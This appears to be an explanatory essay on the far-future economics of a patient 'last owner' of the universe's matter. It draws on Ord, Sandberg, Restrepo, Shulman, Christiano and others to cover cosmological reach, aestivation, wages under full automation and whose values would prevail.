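Even without a race, most of the universe is out of reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are receding too fast for anything leaving today to reach them. Ord calls the part we could still influence the "affectable universe". It has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of those we can observe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond this limit.

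About three galaxies pass out of reach every year, but this is only one part in 5 billion of what remains.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

An owner without rivals could spend a million years improving its probes and lose almost nothing. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the probes even one part in 5 billion faster.

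Ord's figures assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps the same density forever. He says the limits would be roughly similar for some other kinds of dark energy. But if the expansion stopped accelerating, the limits might not apply, and the frontier could stay open for much longer.

The last owner might be unable to use most of the matter it could reach. About 98 per cent of that matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread very thinly between galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that stars and planets make up less than 1 per cent. If the rest is useless, an agent that controlled "nearly all matter" could use only a small fraction of it.

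#### Could one agent control it all?

Messages from much of a domain that large might never be able to reach its owner. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates how much of such a domain could ever send a message home. Distances here exclude the expansion of space, so galaxies keep roughly fixed positions.

1. Let R be the furthest distance that light leaving today can ever travel, and let settlers move at a fraction v of the speed of light. The furthest galaxies they can reach are at a distance of vR.
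2. Settlers who stop at a distance d have used up d/v of the distance light could have travelled. For their message to get home, light must still be able to travel d, so d/v + d can be at most R.
3. This gives d = vR/(1 + v), which is 1/(1 + v) of the furthest distance they can reach.
4. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the part that can send a message home is 1/(1 + v)³ of the whole.

If the owner expands at about 26 per cent of the speed of light, half of its final domain can never send a message home. At nearly the speed of light, the share is seven eighths. Nearly all matter might still serve the owner's goal, but no single agent would be making the decisions.

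Even the parts that can communicate at first will lose contact. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have isolated our Local Group (the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies) from everything else. Other groups and clusters will become isolated at around the same time.

An owner that wanted to keep its matter together could try to bring distant galaxies home before then. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it could gather about 2,700 times the matter in a typical supercluster. But moving galaxies uses matter as fuel, and the owner would end up with less than 8 per cent of everything it could have reached. The estimate assumes that dark matter and thin gas can serve as fuel. The owner would have to accept that loss of matter if it needed everything in one place, but if it wanted monuments and didn't care where they stood, it would do better to build them on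 the spot.

### Does waiting pay when there is nothing left to claim?

An owner that had claimed everything within reach could still gain by waiting if each tonne of matter became more useful over time. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this is true of computation. By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature. A computer must erase bits to correct its errors, and this takes less energy in colder surroundings.

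Space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and is cooling as it expands. After about 1.4 trillion years, it will reach a minimum of about 10^−30 degrees, and the same energy could then erase up to 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. On this estimate, converting the Earth's mass into energy at that time would support more computation than converting the mass of the whole observable universe would now.

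Sandberg and colleagues suggest that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations may have claimed their territory and gone to sleep until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, the term for animals sleeping through the hot season.

The temperature floor also gives a perfectly patient owner a date to start spending. If waiting always increased the amount of computation it could do, the owner would never start, like the monument builder that waits for ever. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". They note that the best date might come well before the temperature reaches its floor, in about 270 billion years, when quantum effects would replace heat as the main cause of errors.

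A 10^30-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is equivalent to a return of only about five billionths of 1 per cent a year. An owner with a higher discount rate would prefer to compute now. Sandberg and colleagues reply that an agent that switched itself off would experience the wait as an instant, so it might not discount the later gain at all. But it could still lose its matter while switched off. If the yearly risk of losing everything was more than about one in 20 billion, the expected gain from waiting until the temperature reached its floor would disappear.

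#### The case against waiting for the cold

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that the owner would gain nothing by waiting. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer's memory and into something else. Sandberg and colleagues assume it has to go into the background radiation of space, which takes less energy when that radiation is cold, but today's universe is full of other things that can absorb it.

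Suppose an owner has a hot rock and a cold one. Until the rocks reach the same temperature, an engine running on the difference can power a device that erases computer memory by moving its disorder into the cold rock. The number of bits the owner can erase depends on how much more disorder the rocks can absorb, not on how cold space is, so it would be the same today as in a trillion years. The argument also applies to other activities that use up order, such as moving stars to make a work of art.

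Bennett and colleagues argue that waiting becomes worthwhile only once the owner controls all accessible matter and has used up all the temperature differences and other kinds of order within it. Until then, it could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use it as another place to put disorder. Even cold, inert matter would be useful for making containers. They conclude that a cooling universe gives a civilisation another reason to take control of as much matter as possible.

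This objection is persuasive because it rests on basic thermodynamics and identifies the assumption that produces the huge gain. However, Bennett and colleagues warn that their model leaves out features of the universe that could matter in the very distant future. If the objection holds, the last owner should first claim what it can, then use it, and save only what is left over for later.

The last owner still shouldn't use everything at once, because fast computation wastes energy through something like friction. In an example by Sandberg and colleagues, a civilisation that used its energy 10,000 times more slowly would get about ten times as many bit erasures out of it, because it would stay cooler. An owner that wanted as much computation as possible might therefore spend its matter over a very long time. An owner that wanted to build monuments wouldn't have this reason to go slowly.

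### Spending without rivals

With its rivals gone, the last owner would have one reason to use matter more slowly, since nobody else could use it first. Suppose ten owners with logarithmic utility share a store of matter and discount the future at 1 per cent a year. Each does best to consume 1 per cent of what is left every year, so together they use 10 per cent a year, and half the store is gone after about seven years. A single owner would also consume 1 per cent a year, but would take about 69 years to use half the store.

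The last owner would no longer need to keep matter in reserve for its defence. Suppose an attacker wins if it has more unused matter than the defender. If the last investor has 1,000 tonnes and its rivals have 50 tonnes between them, it can safely turn at most 950 tonnes into monuments. It can use the rest only once its rivals have spent their reserves. The last owner might therefore wait for its rivals to become harmless, and start spending well after its return had fallen below its discount rate.

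The last owner could never be completely sure that it was alone. Ord describes how an expanding alien civilisation could hide by delaying any visible activity until the light from it could no longer leave the civilisation's territory, so others would notice it only when it arrived. Sandberg and colleagues think that a sleeping civilisation would have to leave machines on guard against both invaders and newcomers that emerged inside its territory. These guards might need very few resources, but an owner that planned to use up everything else would have to leave its defences until last.

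After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space would prevent anyone in another isolated group of galaxies from reaching the last owner, which could then use the matter it had kept for defence against them. By then it would also have lost contact with its own settlements in other groups, and each would have to decide for itself how to spend the matter it held.

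## What the outcome would mean for people and other small owners

By the time the last owner starts to spend, everyone else's share of matter may be close to zero. They could still be rich, because a tiny share of an enormous economy can be worth more than everything people own today.

### A small share can be a large amount

In the patience example, everyone except the patient owner together holds 1 per cent of all wealth after 484 years, whatever the return on investment. But the return determines how much that 1 per cent is worth, because their wealth grows at the rate of return minus their discount rate of 2 per cent.

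| Rate of return | Everyone else's share after 484 years | Their wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | About 2 million times as much |
| 2% | 1% | The same |
| 1% | 1% | Less than a hundredth |

The other owners get poorer when the return falls below their own discount rate. This would happen once the frontier ran out, even if nobody were more patient than they were, so the patient owner's saving doesn't in itself make anyone poorer.

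An owner's share of total wealth matters more for things that nobody can make more of. Trammell and Patel suggest in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that quadrillionaires might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach so far that someone whose wealth had only doubled could no longer afford to go there. They also warn that concentrated ownership would concentrate political and military power, so an owner with 1 per cent could be very rich and still be at the mercy of the largest owner.

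The table uses the same return for small and large owners, but small owners might not earn as much. According to Trammell and Patel, property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house does not help produce robots or computers. Many fast-growing companies are private and take money only from large investors. Small owners who earned 1 per cent while large ones earned 5 per cent would lose wealth during a boom.

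About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. No rate of return would help them, so they would depend on wages or on what others gave them.

### What people without capital would earn

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models wages in an economy where AI can do every kind of work. He assumes that computing power grows without limit, but that replacing a worker always uses some of it.

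1. Some work is a bottleneck, which means that output can't keep growing unless there is more of this work or its price rises without limit. Producing energy is probably an example. Other work, such as live performance, may be supplementary, so the economy can grow without more of it.
2. AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back growth.
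3. A person's work is then worth the compute it saves. If a machine would need h units of compute to do the same work, and each unit adds A to output, the person earns A × h.
4. People whose supplementary work is never automated earn less than this. If they cost more, it would pay to automate their work too.

Labour's share of income is at most H/(Q + H), where H is the compute needed to replicate everyone's work and Q is all the compute in the economy. This share approaches zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy might eventually perform 10^54. With 8 billion people, labour's share would be less than one part in 10^26.

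However, total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Restrepo imagines moving a representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as they used to. If markets already employ everyone where they add most to output, this move can't increase output, so the group must already earn at least its old wages. Some occupations may still pay less than before.

Wages could even keep rising in a version of the model where AI also does research, because better technology makes human work more productive. If compute grows at a rate g, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, the equations imply that output eventually grows at g + g/β and wages at g/β. With g = 10 per cent and β = 2, output grows by 15 per cent a year and wages by 5 per cent.

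But Restrepo accepts that the argument about the AI-free zone fails if production needs scarce resources other than compute and human skill, because the zone would have to compete for them. He expects the harm to be small, since AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and people would earn income from owning these resources. Neither reason applies at the end of the scenario, when the frontier has run out and one agent owns nearly all matter.

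Wages could then be positive but too low to live on. The researcher Carl Shulman says in the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that a human brain uses about 20 watts and a whole body about 100. If energy is the scarce resource and machines can think as efficiently as brains, then, ignoring the cost of the machine, an employer would pay a human thinker no more than the price of 20 watts, a fifth of what the person's body needs.

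Shulman isn't worried about people who can't earn wages. Governments already spend a large part of national output, in some countries about half. If output rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold and they kept redistributing the same share, he says, people could be hundreds of times richer on average. A much smaller share would be enough in a larger economy. If output grew a billionfold and the population stayed the same, one millionth of it, shared equally, would give everyone 1,000 times today's average income.

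He adds the condition that citizens have some political influence or that those in charge are willing to share. If one owner became stronger than everyone else combined, the condition would be met only if that owner were willing to share.

### Did the early spenders lose anything they wanted?

An owner that spends early is acting on its own preferences. The impatient owner in the trustee example would rather have $100 now than $724 in a century. If it spends the $100 and has nothing a century later, it is still better off by its own standards than if someone had made it wait.

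Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. In standard models of saving with complete markets, the outcome is efficient even if the most patient household ends up with nearly everything. A government could take a tonne of matter from the last owner and give it to an owner that had spent everything, but that would make the last owner worse off. Forcing the spender to save from the start would have made it worse off by its own preferences at the time.

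This is a good defence of the ending if every owner lives throughout and never changes its mind, but it is much weaker for families. The households in these models live for ever, whereas in a real family one generation spends the money and another goes without. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, an ancestor weights consumption a century from now at less than 1 per cent of consumption today. The descendants never agreed to this, and without wages they could not rebuild the fortune.

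### What efficiency leaves out

Efficiency also doesn't determine who should own things in the first place. Suppose one agent owns all 100 tonnes of matter and a thousand people own none. As long as the agent has a use for every tonne, this is Pareto efficient, because giving any away would leave the agent worse off. Dividing the matter equally would be efficient too. In a market, people who own nothing can't bid for matter, so their needs don't affect how it's used unless an owner cares about them.

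The same is true of any minds the last owner creates. If it could build monuments faster with machines that suffered, it would have a reason to use them unless it minded their suffering.

It isn't obvious that one owner's goals would produce a worse result than many owners' goals. Suppose ten owners are equally likely to win, and only one of them wants to create happy lives. If each of the ten keeps a tenth of the matter, a tenth of it will certainly go to happy lives. If one takes everything, there is a one-in-ten chance that all of it will go to happy lives and a nine-in-ten chance that none will. The expected number of happy lives is the same in both cases, but the result is less certain with a single owner.

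The gamble is bad for people who are already alive, because they need so little. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If the last owner divided them in proportion to its concerns and gave people one billionth of the weight, people would get 20 galaxies. If it cared only about monuments, they might get nothing. People would therefore gain far more if every possible winner cared about them a little than if only one did and was completely devoted to them.

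The research organisation Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares reaching a mostly great future to sailing to a small, distant island. The voyage is more likely to succeed if the ship can send out smaller boats and not everyone has to arrive. If a single owner was wrong about what was good, or knew and didn't care, nobody else would have enough matter to make up for it.

### An economy with nobody to enjoy it

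Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* describes an ending in which nobody gets anything they want. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the final customer wants to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces its workers and chief executive with machines because machines are more profitable. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies.

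If every company did this, companies might trade only with each other, like the two firms that exchange steel and mining robots for ever. Companies could build roads, open mines and settle other planets. The economy would appear to be growing, but none of its output would reach a consumer.

Alexander thinks such a loop could form only by accident, unless someone rich paid for one. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones can sell to earlier ones, so every chain of customers should lead back to a person. But he worries that a long chain could drift away from what that person wanted. If each of 100 companies served 99 per cent of its customer's purpose, the last would serve only about 37 per cent of the person's purpose. At 95 per cent each, it would serve about 0.6 per cent.

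Bostrom worries about a civilisation far richer and more complex than ours that could be full of agents achieving their goals, but in which nobody is conscious. He compares it to a Disneyland without children. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano similarly fears that nearly all resources might support automation that experiences nothing. Self-interest would not lead such machines to make themselves happier.

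If the last owner spent its wealth, at least one agent would get what it wanted, which would avoid Alexander's problem. Bostrom's problem might remain, because a machine could build all the monuments it wanted without being conscious.

| Ending | Does anyone get what they want? | Does anyone enjoy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies trade steel and robots for ever | No | No |
| A miser guards nearly everything | The miser does | Only if the miser is conscious |
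| An unconscious owner builds monuments | The owner does | No |
| An owner that wants happy lives creates them | The owner does | Yes |

Control by a single owner has one advantage over endless competition. If conscious minds use more resources than unconscious ones, rivals that needed every bit of efficiency might get rid of the conscious ones. An owner without rivals could keep them if it wanted to.

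### Whose values does patience favour?

Christiano is hopeful about what patient owners would want. In *Why might the future be good?*, he rejects the idea that competition favours selfishness, writing that "what natural selection selects for is patience". He argues that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources first as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves.

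Most people's selfish wishes concern the near future, so he expects these wishes to lose influence. When people think about the distant future, they tend to want things that others would also approve of, so he expects altruism to become more influential. He thinks altruists could create most of the world's value even with 1 per cent of its resources. To do that, they would have to get more than 99 times as much value from each tonne as everyone else, which is possible if the others mostly build things that nobody enjoys.

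An altruist's probes could also spread to the frontier as fast as anyone's and start creating happy lives only when there was nothing left to claim. Even if the extra instructions for doing this slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years.

But altruists aren't the only people who care about the distant future. *Should we expect the future to be good?* responds to Christiano with a model of competing groups. Altruists start as 1 per cent of the population and fanatics as 0.2 per cent, while everyone else cares mainly about the short term. Altruism spreads 50 per cent faster than short-term values, and fanaticism 80 per cent faster. The altruists' share rises to just over a fifth of the population and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps growing. The figures are invented, and the essay concedes that no fanatical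 group is likely to keep such an advantage for ever. Still, the example shows how altruists could outcompete people with short-term values and then lose ground to fanatics.

Altruists may also hesitate more, because they worry about doing irreversible harm and many aren't sure their present values are right. They have a reason to spend early too, since people are suffering now, but an altruist who gives everything away today won't be among the last owners. Present suffering is one answer to Hanson's challenge in *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* to people who say they care about the distant future but don't invest for it.

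An AI system or an investment fund could also be perfectly patient without caring about anyone. Patience would give neither it nor an equally patient altruist an advantage over the other.

The agent's goals would probably come from whoever built or bought it, and most people spend mainly on themselves and their families. About 3 per cent of American household spending went to gifts and charity in 2019. Someone buying an AI system usually wants it to work for them rather than for humanity. Extremely rich owners might satisfy their selfish wants and have most of their matter left for moral goals, but people today are many times richer than their ancestors, and it isn't clear that they give away a larger share.

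Christiano's expectation that selfishness will fade also depends partly on people dying. A person who could live for a million years would have a selfish reason to save for nearly all of that time. Christiano conceded to a reader that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, a possibility his argument had not addressed. If the most patient owners acquired their goals during that transition, the last owner's purpose could depend on what a few developers and their customers happened to want at the time.
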